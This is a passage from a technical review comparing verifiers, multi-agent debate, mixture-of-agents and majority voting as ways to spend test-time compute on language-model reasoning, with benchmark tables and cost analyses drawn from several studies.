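Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-8B to compare two solutions, explain its judgment and rate each from 0 to 10. The training penalized confident mistakes most, which encouraged the verifier to give middling scores when it was unsure. The system samples two solutions and generates more only if the verifier judges both wrong. When allowed enough samples, it was about as accurate as voting and used from a third as many tokens to the same number. On AIME 2025, with solutions from Qwen3-32B, it reached 77% accuracy with 75% of the tokens voting used.

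Much of that saving comes from stopping early, which is also possible with a vote once the first few answers agree. The verifier has an advantage when the first two solutions reach the same wrong answer. In a vote, their agreement would count in favor of that answer, but this verifier had learned to recognize many such cases.

In *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) get a verdict on a solution with almost no extra compute. They add a special token that switches on a small trained module inside the solver. The module uses the keys and values already in the cache, so the model does not have to reread the solution, and it estimates the solution's correctness in a single pass. This makes λ in the cost formula close to zero.

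The table shows the results with Qwen3-4B, using 128 chains unless a row gives a different number. In the last row, the system drops the lower-scoring half of the chains after every 300 tokens until one is left.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Approximate cost in full chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain | 60.3% | 46.7% | 1 |
| Majority vote | 75.4% | 66.5% | 128 |
| Vote weighted by the verifier | 83.3% | 69.3% | 128 |
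| Highest-scoring chain | 73.4% | 53.9% | 128 |
| Halving every 300 tokens | 67.0% | 49.0% | 13 |

Weighting the vote gained 7.9 points on AIME 2024 and 2.8 on AIME 2025 with almost no extra compute. Across Zhuang and colleagues' tests, weighted voting also scored on average more than 10 points higher than the kind of best-of-N that returns the single highest-scoring chain, which can fail because of one inflated score.

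The paper also reports token savings of up to 90%, but these come from dropping chains early, as in the last row. That version was 8.4 and 17.5 points less accurate than the ordinary vote. The tokens it uses would be enough for a vote over about 13 full chains of 6,000 tokens each, which would be the fairer comparison. The method also needs access to the model's internals and separate training for each model.

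*Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (Qu, 2026) describes a system that sends fewer candidates to the verifier. Llama 3.2 1B proposes next steps in a structured form. Simple rules discard the invalid ones, and a small model ranks the rest. The system sends more of them to the verifier, a process reward model, when the ranking suggests the choice is uncertain. On MATH-500, the system solved 55.2% of problems with an average of 44.8 verifier calls. Beam search, which keeps the few best partial solutions after each step, solved 51.8% with 64 calls.

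The abstract reports a 44% saving, but going from 64 calls to 44.8 saves only 30%. Qu assumes that verifier calls use most of the compute. This is reasonable for a slow or compute-heavy verifier, but a process reward model only reads and scores candidates, so generating them may take longer than checking them. The results table also lists 64 verifier calls for majority voting, which uses none.

*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines step-by-step checking with a vote. A 1.5-billion-parameter solver proposes one step at a time. Two versions of a 7-billion-parameter verifier estimate whether the step is right and whether the solution is likely to reach a correct answer. The system accepts the step with a probability that depends on both scores, or samples another, up to five. It builds five solutions this way and takes a majority vote.

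The table gives average accuracy over five benchmarks in mathematics, science, common sense and logic. Arithmetic is in trillions of operations per MATH problem.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens written | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 47.9% | 587 | 2.1 |
| Vote, 25 samples | 56.2% | 14,778 | 44.6 |
| Weighted vote, 5 samples | 54.5% | 2,964 | 52.0 |
| Weighted vote, 25 samples | 59.4% | 14,791 | 253.1 |
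| Beam search by step score | 46.0% | 19,837 | 338.9 |
| Guided steps, then a vote | 63.1% | 15,179 | 290.2 |

The guided method beat the 25-sample vote by 6.9 points with about the same number of written tokens, but it used 6.5 times as much arithmetic. The same arithmetic could produce about 160 plain samples. Going from five samples to 25 raised the vote's accuracy by 3.2 points. If going from 25 to 160 raised it by the same amount, the vote would reach about 60%, and the guided method would probably still be more accurate, but by much less.

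With five samples, the weighted vote was 1.5 points more accurate than a plain vote, and both required generating about the same number of tokens. But a plain vote over 25 samples took less compute than the weighted vote and was 1.7 points more accurate.

Another option is to use a model the size of the verifier as the solver. The guided 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 81.1% of 500 MATH problems. In the refinement experiments described earlier, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 79.0% on MATH-500 with an eight-sample vote. At about 600 tokens per solution, that vote would take less than a quarter of the arithmetic used by the guided model and its verifier. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different settings.

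Relying too heavily on a verifier can reduce accuracy. Beam search was less accurate on average than a single sample, despite using about 160 times the arithmetic, because it kept only the steps the verifier scored highest. The verifier was trained on mathematics, and on science questions and harder olympiad problems, accuracy eventually fell as the beam widened. Random acceptance and a final vote made the guided method less sensitive to individual scoring errors.

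### Declining to answer

A system can also use a verifier to decide whether to answer. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that rewrites each solution as a chain of justified steps, has language models judge every step, and then certifies the answer or declines to give one. On 100 graduate-level science questions, the solver's first answers were right 56.3% of the time. The certified answers were right 87.6% of the time, but the system certified only 35% of its attempts.

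A vote can also be selective, by answering only when enough samples agree. The verification system wrote 44,761 tokens per question, about as many as eight and a half ordinary answers. A selective vote with eight samples answered 35 of the 100 questions and got 82.9% of those right. The accuracy of the two methods differed by 4.8 points, with a 95% interval from −8.2 to 18.5, so we can't tell from this experiment which is better. The comparison also favors the verifier because it leaves out the tokens the verifier read, and counting those would have allowed the vote 19 samples.

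The system spent much of its verification compute on work that never reached a judge. In a separate test, 52 of the 88 completed questions ended because the system could not turn the solution into a valid chain of steps. Refusals to answer were therefore often due to formatting failures, and were weak evidence about whether the solution was right.

The system also returns its chain of steps, which a user could inspect. Gupta and colleagues had outside language models review the certified chains without the answer key, and the reviewers accepted only 61 to 68% of them. No human experts checked the chains, so some of the rejections may be mistakes. But the system's judges may also have missed errors, since they were copies of Qwen3-14B, which caught only about 37% of the wrong steps in the olympiad solutions.

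## Does debate between models beat voting at the same cost?

Debate usually does not beat voting when both use the same amount of compute. Debate beats a single answer on most tasks where the model has room to improve, but a majority vote over the same number of answers does about as well and requires models to read far less text. Where debate beats voting, it leads by about one point, which could be due to chance or to choosing the best settings after seeing the scores. Mixture-of-agents, a related method, has a larger lead, but only on one model.

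### The original protocol and its claim

In 2023, Du and colleagues introduced a form of debate in which three agents each answer and then revise once, for a total of six calls. They prompted each agent to use the other solutions "as additional information" when revising, but did not tell it to look for errors.

Du and colleagues reported that debate between models improved mathematical and strategic reasoning, as well as performance on factual questions and short biographies. They mostly compared debate with a single model's answer. On grade-school mathematics problems, debate led voting by no more than the uncertainty in each score. Huang, Chen and colleagues later ran the same three-agent debate on GSM8K and found that it did no better than a vote over an equal number of answers.

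### What a debate writes and reads

Suppose n agents each answer R times and every answer has T tokens. The agents write nRT tokens. At each of the R − 1 revisions, every agent reads n − 1 answers from its peers, so together they read

n(n − 1)(R − 1)T

tokens of peer answers. Writing grows in proportion to the number of agents, but reading grows roughly with its square.

Many systems also keep the whole conversation in the prompt, including each agent's own answers. An agent then reads n answers at its first revision, 2n at its second and so on, so the group reads n²R(R − 1)T/2 tokens in total. The table counts answers instead of tokens.

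| Agents | Answers per agent | Answers written | Peer answers read | Answers read with the whole conversation in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 8 | 40 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 20 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 12 | 27 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 | 40 | 75 |
| 7 | 3 | 21 | 84 | 147 |

The last column is an upper estimate because it ignores prompt caching.

By these counts, if a question is a third as long as an answer, three agents that each answer three times process 39 answer lengths of text, including the question, while nine independent samples require 12. The ratio is 3.25, close to the 3.42 that Ferreira and colleagues measured.

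Reading can also fill the context window, the most text a model can process at once. When three agents could each think for up to 40,960 tokens, their third prompts reached 100,000 to 112,000 tokens, close to the software's limit of 131,072.

### Twenty-three small models

Ferreira and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons. They compared the nine-call debates discussed earlier, each between three copies of the same model, with a vote over nine independent answers from that model. The table gives average accuracy over the 23 models.

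| Task | One answer | Debate | Vote over nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU (academic multiple choice) | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |
| Average | 80.4% | 84.4% | 84.8% |

Only the difference on CommonsenseQA is statistically significant, and it favors voting. Each model answered 100 questions per task, so individual models' scores are imprecise, but the averages over 23 models are more precise. Voting did about as well as debate while processing less text and taking less time.

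The models also wrote biographies of 40 computer scientists, and a panel of other language models checked the claims. Debate scored 55.6% and nine independent drafts scored 64.6%. This lead is hard to use because a reader needs one biography, and the higher score pools the claims from all nine drafts, with no vote to choose among them.

Software limits nearly changed the conclusion twice. At first, debate trailed the vote by 1.84 points when both used the same spread of temperatures. Five models that write long chains of thought had filled their context windows, so their agents returned empty answers in the last round. The scoring program marked these wrong. With larger windows, the gap shrank to 0.06 points.

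The other limit favored debate. Debate led the vote by 3.2 points on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, but the software limited eight reasoning models to 4,096 thinking tokens per answer, which cut off many of the independent samples. In later rounds, the debaters could start from their peers' answers and finish sooner. After the researchers raised the limit to 40,960 tokens, debate scored 54.3% and the vote 54.9%.

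In those corrected runs, the models wrote a median of 0.6 times as many tokens in debate as in the vote. On hard questions, debate may therefore let models write somewhat fewer tokens, but they have to read many more. Testing this would require limiting the vote to the same number of written tokens, or about five or six answers.

### Thinking again without the other answers

A debate gives each agent a second attempt and the other agents' answers. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separated the effects of the two. Five GPT-4o agents answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. If all five agreed, the answer stood. They disagreed on about a fifth of the questions, and on 1,040 of these each agent answered again under three conditions. In the first, it saw only its own earlier answer. In the second, it also saw the other four agents' answers,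 and in the third, it saw their reasoning as well. A vote among the five then decided the final answer.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 75.13% | 700 |
| Vote over five answers | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| Reconsidering alone, then a vote | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Seeing the other answers, then a vote | 77.18% | 4,522 |
| Seeing answers and reasoning, then a vote | 77.35% | 7,019 |

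Full debate and solitary reconsideration were equally accurate, with a 95% interval of ±0.59 percentage points for the difference. Compared with solitary reconsideration, debate corrected 107 group answers and made 107 others wrong, while using 57% more tokens.

That percentage understates how many tokens the exchange itself used, because both totals include the first five answers and neither method reopened the questions all the agents agreed on. For each reopened question, reconsidering alone took about 4,600 extra tokens and full debate took about 16,600, or 3.6 times as many. Seeing the other answers without the reasoning took hardly more tokens than reconsidering alone.

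Debate improved the agents' individual accuracy, but not the accuracy of the group's vote. On the reopened questions, the agents averaged 45.9% after full debate and 42.2% after reconsidering alone.

This experiment does not include a vote over ten answers, which would have used about as many tokens as the full debate. But more samples might not have helped much, because Hao and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so the answers would vary little.

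### One longer chain of thought

The tokens used in a debate could instead let a single model think for longer. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, limited the number of thinking tokens, which are those used for intermediate reasoning. The single model received the whole allowance. In the debate, two agents shared it. They answered separately and criticized each other's answers, and then a final model call picked one. In a third method, several agents answered independently and a judge chose among their answers.

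They tested four models on two sets of questions that require several facts at once. The table averages all eight combinations.

| Limit on thinking tokens | One chain | Debate | Independent answers and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

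Debate's large lead at the 100-token limit is misleading. Nearly 90% of it comes from two Gemini models, and in Google's interface the limit is only a guide that the model may exceed. The other models had too few tokens to reason usefully under any method.

At the higher limits, the methods used different numbers of tokens, because a model may stop before it reaches its limit. With a limit of 10,000 tokens on one of the question sets, Qwen3-30B used 1,307 thinking tokens and scored 26.3% working alone, and used 4,061 and scored 24.0% in a debate. Debate did not score higher on average, even though it used more tokens.

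The main exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder question set. With a limit of 5,000, it scored 47.0% in debate and 41.9% alone. When prompted to compare several interpretations of the question first, the single model scored 45.5%, so most of the gap may have come from how much reasoning the model produced before answering.

These results compare debate with one chain, not with a majority vote. The third method is closer to a vote, but a model chooses the answer, and small models are worse at this than simple counting. Debate beat the third method at every limit except the highest, where they tied.

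### A 70-billion-parameter model and mixture-of-agents

The best results for models that read one another's answers come from Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*. They tested 34 settings of four methods with Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions.

One method was mixture-of-agents, which arranges calls in layers. In the first layer, several copies of the model, called proposers, answer independently. In the next layer, each proposer combines all the previous layer's answers into a new one. A single aggregator then uses the last layer's answers to write the final answer. Prompts include answers from only the previous layer, so they do not keep growing as they do in a long debate.

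| Method | Best setting | Calls | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain | | 1 | 64.3% |
| Majority vote | 10 samples | 10 | 68.7% |
| Debate | 4 agents, 2 answers each | 8 | 70.0% |
| Mixture-of-agents | 5 proposers, 4 layers | 16 | 71.4% |

Debate was 1.3 points ahead of the vote, and mixture-of-agents was 2.7 points ahead. Self-refinement scored below a single chain.

Wunderlich and colleagues compared methods by estimated processing time. Their formula estimates reading and writing separately, each as the time for the arithmetic or for loading the model's weights, whichever is longer. With their settings, writing a token takes about 0.18 ms and reading one in a long prompt about 0.014 ms, so reading takes about a twelfth as long as writing. The providers in the earlier price comparison charged between an eighth and a third as much for reading as for writing. The formula also leaves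 out the growing cache and the wait for the slowest agent in each round. All of this makes debate look cheaper than it would be in many real systems.

However, a stricter count would probably not have reversed the result. In the best debate, the agents wrote eight answers and read sixteen, twelve from peers and four of their own. That is equivalent to about nine samples by the time estimate, or 24 by total tokens. The researchers also tried a vote over 20 samples, but it scored no higher than the vote over ten, so voting had stopped improving on this model.

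Mixture-of-agents takes in even more text. Its best setting generated 16 answers and took in 55 as input, for a total of 71 answer lengths. A much smaller version, with three proposers and one aggregator, reached 70.1% with four calls, beating a ten-sample vote. That would be the most useful result in the paper if it holds up on other models.

The sample is small for differences of this size. Debate beats the vote by 13 questions out of 1,000, and mixture-of-agents beats it by 27. The paper gives each score an uncertainty of about three points, but the differences are somewhat more certain than that because every method answered the same questions. If one method was right and the other wrong on 10% of the questions, the margin of error on their difference would be about two points either way. Debate's lead of 1.3 points would be within that margin, while mixture-of-agents' lead of 2.7 points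 would exceed it.

Picking the best setting after the test also favors methods with more settings. The researchers tried 12 debates and 15 versions of mixture-of-agents, but only three sizes of vote. If all the debates and votes were equally good, the best of the 12 debates would still beat the best of the three votes by about half a point through luck, under the same assumption about disagreement. Wunderlich and colleagues answer that the pattern is similar across neighboring settings, on a second benchmark and with an 8-billion-parameter model. This supports mixture-of-agents more than debate, because mixture-of-agents was consistently more efficient than voting, while debate was more efficient only with more agents than rounds.

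### A debate matched by calls

Huang and Caragea (2025), in *MADIAVE*, tested debate on product listings. The model had to use a product's photo and title to infer an attribute that the text did not state, such as shape. On 1,610 products, they reported 87.91% for two debating GPT-4o agents that answered five times each, 86.69% for a vote over ten answers and 85.68% for a single answer.

Another table in the same paper gives only 86.83% for that debate. The higher figure matches the average obtained by taking the best round separately for each of five product categories, which requires knowing the right answers. At 86.83%, debate led the vote by about two products. (The category scores in that row actually average 87.2%, which would make the lead about eight.)

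A shorter debate, in which two agents each answered twice, scored 87.42% with four calls and got about 12 more products right than the ten-call vote. This was the best of seven settings, though, and adding agents lowered the score. With five agents, the debate also took ten calls but scored 86.15%, below the vote. The second round also added delay. With six different models, a debate took 1.8 to 2.6 times as long as one answer.

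Comparing debate and voting at an equal number of calls ignores the extra tokens debate processes when models read each other's answers. Huang and Caragea argue that matching tokens instead is hard because prompts grow by different amounts. In this task the answers were only about 80 to 190 tokens long, so reading them probably took little compute compared with processing the photo again at every call.

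### Why the results differ

| Study | Model and task | What both methods shared | Alternative to debate | Debate's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferreira and colleagues | 23 open models, four tasks | Calls, and nearly the same written tokens | Vote over nine | −0.4 |
| Hao and colleagues | GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | Calls | Reconsidering alone, then a vote | 0.0 |
| Tran and Kiela | Four models, questions requiring several facts | A limit of 10,000 thinking tokens | One chain | −0.6 |
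| Wunderlich and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B, MMLU-Pro | Roughly the same estimated time | Vote over ten | +1.3 |
| Huang and Caragea | GPT-4o, product attributes | Calls | Vote over ten | +0.1 to +1.2 |

How researchers matched costs explains less of this than one might expect. Counting only calls or generated tokens favors debate, yet debate only tied with voting on the 23 small models. On Llama 3.1 70B, voting had stopped improving with extra samples.

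The number of exchanges matters more. In a separate test with ten teams of mixed models, Ferreira and colleagues found an average accuracy of 84.6% from a vote on the first answers, 87.2% after one exchange and 87.4% after two. The second exchange used three of the nine calls and added only 0.2 points. Their main comparison therefore wasted calls on a second exchange, while the best debates on Llama 3.1 70B and on the product listings stopped after one. Comparing a six-call debate with a vote over six answers would be fairer, though the result would probably still be close.

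Model strength may also affect which method does better. Ferreira and colleagues also tested their 23 models on MMLU-Pro, where voting beat debate by 2.0 points on average, the opposite of the result for Llama 3.1 70B. Two of the weakest models, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, account for two thirds of that lead, and the median gap was one point. A weak model may gain little from reading other weak answers. But the largest model in the group, Llama-4-Scout, scored 70% in debate and 71% by voting, which gives no sign that debate overtakes voting as models get larger.

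Some of these MMLU-Pro scores also look unreliable. For three Qwen3.5 models, the vote over nine answers was 8 to 11 points less accurate than a single answer. A vote should rarely do so much worse than one of its own samples, so a token limit may still have cut off some of the answers.

The remaining differences are about as large as the sampling error. For a single model with a modern chain of thought, none of these experiments shows a clear, repeatable advantage for debate over voting at the same cost.

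### Does mixing different models help?

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so debate might help more when the models differ. Ferreira and colleagues formed 80 teams of three different models and compared each team's debate with a vote over nine answers, three from each member. Debate scored 88.4% and the vote 89.4%, a difference of 1.04 points (95% interval 0.52 to 1.61). On a second set of questions, the vote led by 0.93 points.

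Mixing models helped, but voting was enough to get the benefit. In 19 cases, a debating team of weak or middling models beat its best member by at least 10 points. The average gain in these cases was 13.5 points for debate and 16.4 for voting, even though the researchers had picked the cases where debate did well. Giving more weight to the votes of more accurate models widened voting's overall lead over debate to 1.35 points.

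Debate matched or beat voting in a few cases. Teams of three strong models scored 0.44 points higher with debate. Debates among five agents drawn from four models tied overall with a vote over 15 answers. They won by 2.8 points on MMLU when two of the five agents used the weakest model, but with so many combinations tested, one such win could be chance.

Mixing strong and weak models can substantially reduce accuracy when the strong model has to read the weak one's output. Wunderlich and colleagues replaced the proposers in their best mixture-of-agents with an 8-billion-parameter model and kept the 70-billion-parameter aggregator. Accuracy fell from 71.4% to 52.9%, 11 points below the larger model's accuracy with a single chain. Three large and two small proposers in four layers scored 67.5%, compared with 70.1% for three large proposers in two layers. Huang and Caragea also found that in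 debates between unequal models, the weaker model improved but the stronger one often gave up correct answers.

Assigning different personas to copies of one model is a simpler way to create variety, but it also failed. Ferreira and colleagues wrote 50 unusual characters, including a Zen master and a forensic pathologist, and chose the three that each model represented most differently. Debates between these personas averaged 81.9% accuracy, compared with 84.4% for a plain debate. Teams of three nearly identical personas did even worse on commonsense questions, losing 7.3 points, so the loss seems to come from playing a role at all.

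## Why does debate often add so little to a vote?

Debate often adds little to a vote because reading each other's answers makes agents more alike without reliably moving them towards the right answer. A vote works best when the voters make different mistakes, so individual agents can improve without improving the vote. When token limits are tight, reading other answers also leaves an agent less room for its own reasoning.

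### Debate as a series of fair bets

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) proved that, under certain assumptions, each round of debate can raise or lower an agent's belief in the right answer, but the expected change is always zero. This makes the belief a martingale, like a gambler's money in a series of fair bets.

In the model, an agent has a positive number for each possible answer, and its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total. The probability that the agent gives an answer equals its belief in that answer. The agent then reads the group's answers, including its own, and adds one to an answer's number each time that answer appears. The reasoning behind the answers does not affect the update. The proof also requires the agent's belief in the right answer to equal the average belief of the agents whose answers it reads. This condition holds for identical copies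 that all read one another's answers.

Suppose an agent's numbers add up to A and its belief in the right answer is p, so the right answer's number is pA. If the agent reads n answers, on average np of them are right, and its expected new belief is

(pA + np) / (A + n) = p.

For example, five identical agents each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so p is 60%. If four of their five answers are right, each agent's belief in the right answer rises to 70%. If two are right, it falls to 50%. On average three are right, which leaves it at 60%.

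The vote can get worse even though the average belief stays the same. In this example, a vote over the five first answers is right 68.3% of the time. After the agents read one another's answers, a second vote is right only 66.7% of the time, because a lucky or unlucky first round now affects all five agents. Using the second round to collect more independent answers would have worked better, since a vote over nine such answers is right about 73% of the time.

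### How well the model fits

Choi and colleagues ran debates among five copies of Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B on seven benchmarks and found that the agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round. The model predicts this, but the result does not show that the agents ignored the reasoning they read, because accuracy would also stay flat if good arguments corrected about as many answers as persuasive bad ones made wrong.

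In some of their results, debate does not look neutral. On 100 arithmetic questions, a single Qwen agent was right 81% of the time, and a vote over five first answers was right 99% of the time. After three rounds of debate, the vote was right only 67% of the time, so debate must have spoiled more answers than it fixed. Arithmetic also accounts for voting's whole lead over debate with Qwen. On the other six benchmarks, the first vote averaged 73.2% and a two-round debate averaged 73.4%, although the debate used three times as many answers.

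Debate can also raise agents' average belief in the correct answer. In the GPT-4o experiment by Hao and colleagues, individual agents did better on disputed questions after debate than after reconsidering alone, but the vote did not. In *When Debate Helps*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found no gain from round to round with Qwen2.5-3B but a lasting gain with Qwen3-4B. The martingale is therefore more useful as a baseline than as a general rule about how language models behave.

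### Changes that break the balance

The proof no longer applies if right answers influence the agents more than wrong ones do. Choi and colleagues tested an extreme case in which an agent that gave the right answer kept it for the rest of the debate. This raised Qwen's average accuracy after five rounds from about 71% to 83%, but it requires knowing the right answers in advance.

They also tried two rules that a real system could use. One made an agent keep its answer if it matched the previous round's majority. The other gave an agent a 30% chance of adopting the majority answer. With two rounds, both rules raised Qwen's average from 73.3% to about 76.3%, still below the 76.9% scored by the vote before any debate. Both rules treat the majority answer as correct, so they mostly prevent debate from losing what the vote had already gained.

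Confidence could provide a better signal. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that expected belief in the right answer rises if confident answers are more likely to be right and agents give them more weight. But small models may not state their confidence accurately enough. *The Cost of Consensus* reports that three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters gave 78.5 to 95.6% of their first answers the maximum confidence of 100. The correlation between confidence and correctness ranged from 0.02 to 0.17, where 0 means no relationship.

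More varied first answers raise the chance of success at the start, and a vote can use that improvement without any debate. They do not break the martingale, so debate still does not move models toward the right answer on average. Training can change this. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), debate training makes a model's private critique of what it reads more likely to favor the right answer.

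*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) compares the martingale result with a 2025 proof by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat the first vote. In that proof, the agents are more likely to be right in the next round if one of their current answers fits the truth strongly. The two results don't contradict each other because they start from different assumptions. In practice, whether debate helps depends on how often a good answer persuades the agents more than a bad one does.

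### Reading can leave less room to think

Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, studied agents with one limit on everything they read and write. Suppose the limit, or window, is W tokens, the question takes q, fixed instructions take c and each peer's message takes m. An agent in a group of n then has

g = W − q − c − (n − 1)m

tokens left to think. An agent that only votes reads no messages, so it has W − q − c.

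The table uses the lengths from their GSM8K experiments (q = 128, c = 64 and m = 320) and a window of 2,000 tokens. The accuracy column comes from the curve they fitted to single answers by Qwen2.5-7B, 87.4% × g^6.9 / (g^6.9 + 256^6.9). The last column accounts for agents' tendency to make mistakes on the same questions.

| Agents | Tokens left to think | Accuracy of one answer | Effective votes if ρ = 0.3 |
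|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,808 | 87% | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1,168 | 87% | 1.9 |
| 5 | 528 | 87% | 2.3 |
| 6 | 208 | 17% | 2.4 |

Using up to five agents barely lowers accuracy because each still has room for a full solution. With a sixth, most solutions no longer fit, and a seventh would leave no room for any.

### Five agents, about two votes

The number of effective votes is

n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)),

where ρ is the correlation between the agents' errors. If ρ is 0, n agents are worth n independent votes. If ρ is 1, they are worth one vote. With five agents and ρ = 0.3, the result is 5/2.2, or about 2.3. However many agents join, the number cannot exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

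Even this is optimistic for the models that Nguyen and colleagues tested. They measured correlations of 0.34 to 0.80 between the agents' errors before the agents had read anything from one another. Five agents are worth 2.1 independent votes at a correlation of 0.34, and 1.2 at 0.80. The errors were correlated because some questions are hard for every copy of a model.

Correlation therefore limits ordinary voting too, which is why adding more agents soon stops helping. But it doesn't explain why debate does worse than a vote among the same agents. For that to happen, debate must leave the agents less room to think or make their answers more alike.

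To choose a group size, Nguyen and colleagues multiply the square root of the number of effective votes by the right answer's lead over the most common wrong one. If an agent is right with probability β, and a share s of its wrong answers are the most common one, this lead is β − (1 − β)s. With β = 0.6 and s = 0.5, the lead is 0.4. With the same s, the lead becomes negative if β falls below one third, and extra votes then reinforce the wrong answer. Groups sized this way from tests of single agents were on average 1.4 points less accurate than groups of the best size.

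### How often do agents share one window?

Nguyen and colleagues compared debate with voting in 980 settings, combining five models of 3 to 12 billion parameters, four benchmarks, seven windows and groups of two to eight agents. Voting matched or beat debate in 93% of them. Voting was significantly better in 57% and debate in 0.5%. Each agent in a debate revised its answer once, so debate took twice as many calls as a vote among the same number of agents.

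That 93% depends heavily on the windows tested, which ran from 1,200 to 6,500 tokens. At 1,200 tokens, voting led by 42 points. In many of those settings the formula left almost no room, so the software gave each agent the minimum of 64 tokens. Excluding those cases, voting led by 13.7 points. In another test of Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, with windows of 6,000 to 32,000 tokens, the two methods were indistinguishable.

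Many real systems have far more room. Four messages of 320 tokens take up about 1% of a 131,072-token window, the limit in the reasoning-model debates described earlier. If a system gives each answer its own token allowance, reading messages doesn't reduce the tokens available for reasoning. In the formula, m is then effectively zero, and the largest available group is best under the theory. The assumption of a shared window better fits a small model on a device with little memory, or a system with one cap on all the tokens an agent processes.

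Long reasoning can bring the problem back, as it did in those debates, where the prompts nearly filled the context window. Systems can avoid this by passing on only short summaries or final answers. A company may also set a total token budget that counts reading and writing equally. But reading usually costs less, so larger groups are more worthwhile than the basic formula implies.

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether reading a peer's answer helps when models have plenty of room to write, allowing each of two models 2,048 tokens. After reading one peer's answer, Qwen2.5-7B was 2.0 points less accurate on GSM8K and 3.8 points less accurate on MMLU-Pro than when it revised alone, while Falcon3-7B was 2.3 and 4.1 points more accurate. A larger window would therefore not be enough to make debate better than voting for every model.

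### Ten agents with and without peers

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna tested how reading other agents' answers affects a revision. Ten copies of a model answered a question, revised their answers twice and then voted. In the debate condition, each copy read its own last answer and the other nine copies' answers, stated confidence and shortened reasoning. In solitary self-correction, each copy reread only its own answer. In a third condition, the text from other copies came from unrelated problems, which lengthened the prompt without adding relevant evidence.

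The questions came from GSM-Hard, which puts large, unusual numbers into grade-school math problems, and MMLU-Hard, a selection of questions on subjects such as college physics and formal logic. Qwen's GSM-Hard row uses 1,017 questions, and the other rows use 100 each. Every figure is an average of three runs.

| Model and benchmark | One answer | Debate | Irrelevant peer text | Self-correction | Tokens, debate | Tokens, self-correction |
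|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% | 18,240 | 5,396 |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% | 23,816 | 10,707 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% | 17,809 | 5,335 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% | 17,401 | 6,170 |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Hard | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 28,631 | 12,831 |
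| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Hard | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% | 18,723 | 7,009 |

Debate scored below solitary self-correction in every row of the table, though the differences for Llama were not significant. The paper reports that debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens, but the totals in the table give a range of 2.2 to 3.4. Debate used the most tokens per problem with Ministral on MMLU-Hard, where it used 28,631, the figure given in the abstract. The introduction instead gives the maximum as 23,816, which is Ministral's figure for GSM-Hard.

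A second attempt helped much more than seeing peers' answers did. On GSM-Hard, at least one of Qwen's ten first answers was right on only 39.7% of questions, yet the group reached 61.0% after revising without seeing peers' answers. The first answers may have been less accurate because the first prompt asked for at most four lines of reasoning.

One longer answer was sometimes enough. On MMLU-Hard, a single Qwen agent prompted to work carefully and verify its answer also scored 66.7%, using just 619 tokens. The same approach failed on GSM-Hard with Ministral, which scored 18.7%.

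### Conformity

Bertalanič and Fortuna describe three ways in which debate fails. One is conformity, which they describe as agents giving up their own reasoning to adopt the majority's answer. They report conformity of up to 85.5%, for Qwen on MMLU-Hard, but this is not the share of agents that gave in to their peers. The definitions in the paper's appendices include every agent whose answer matches the majority's, even those that already held that answer. An average of 87.2% of the Qwen agents already agreed in the first round, before any agent had read another's work.

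The extra agreement caused by peers is a better measure. Agreement among the Qwen agents ended at 90.1% after debate and 81.7% after self-correction on MMLU-Hard, and at 83.5% and 73.0% on GSM-Hard. Peers therefore added about 8 to 11 percentage points of agreement, but accuracy was lower than without them.

When each Qwen agent read two peers instead of nine, accuracy was about the same on both benchmarks and the debate used less than half as many tokens. This two-peer debate still used more tokens than self-correction and scored lower.

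### Losing the thread

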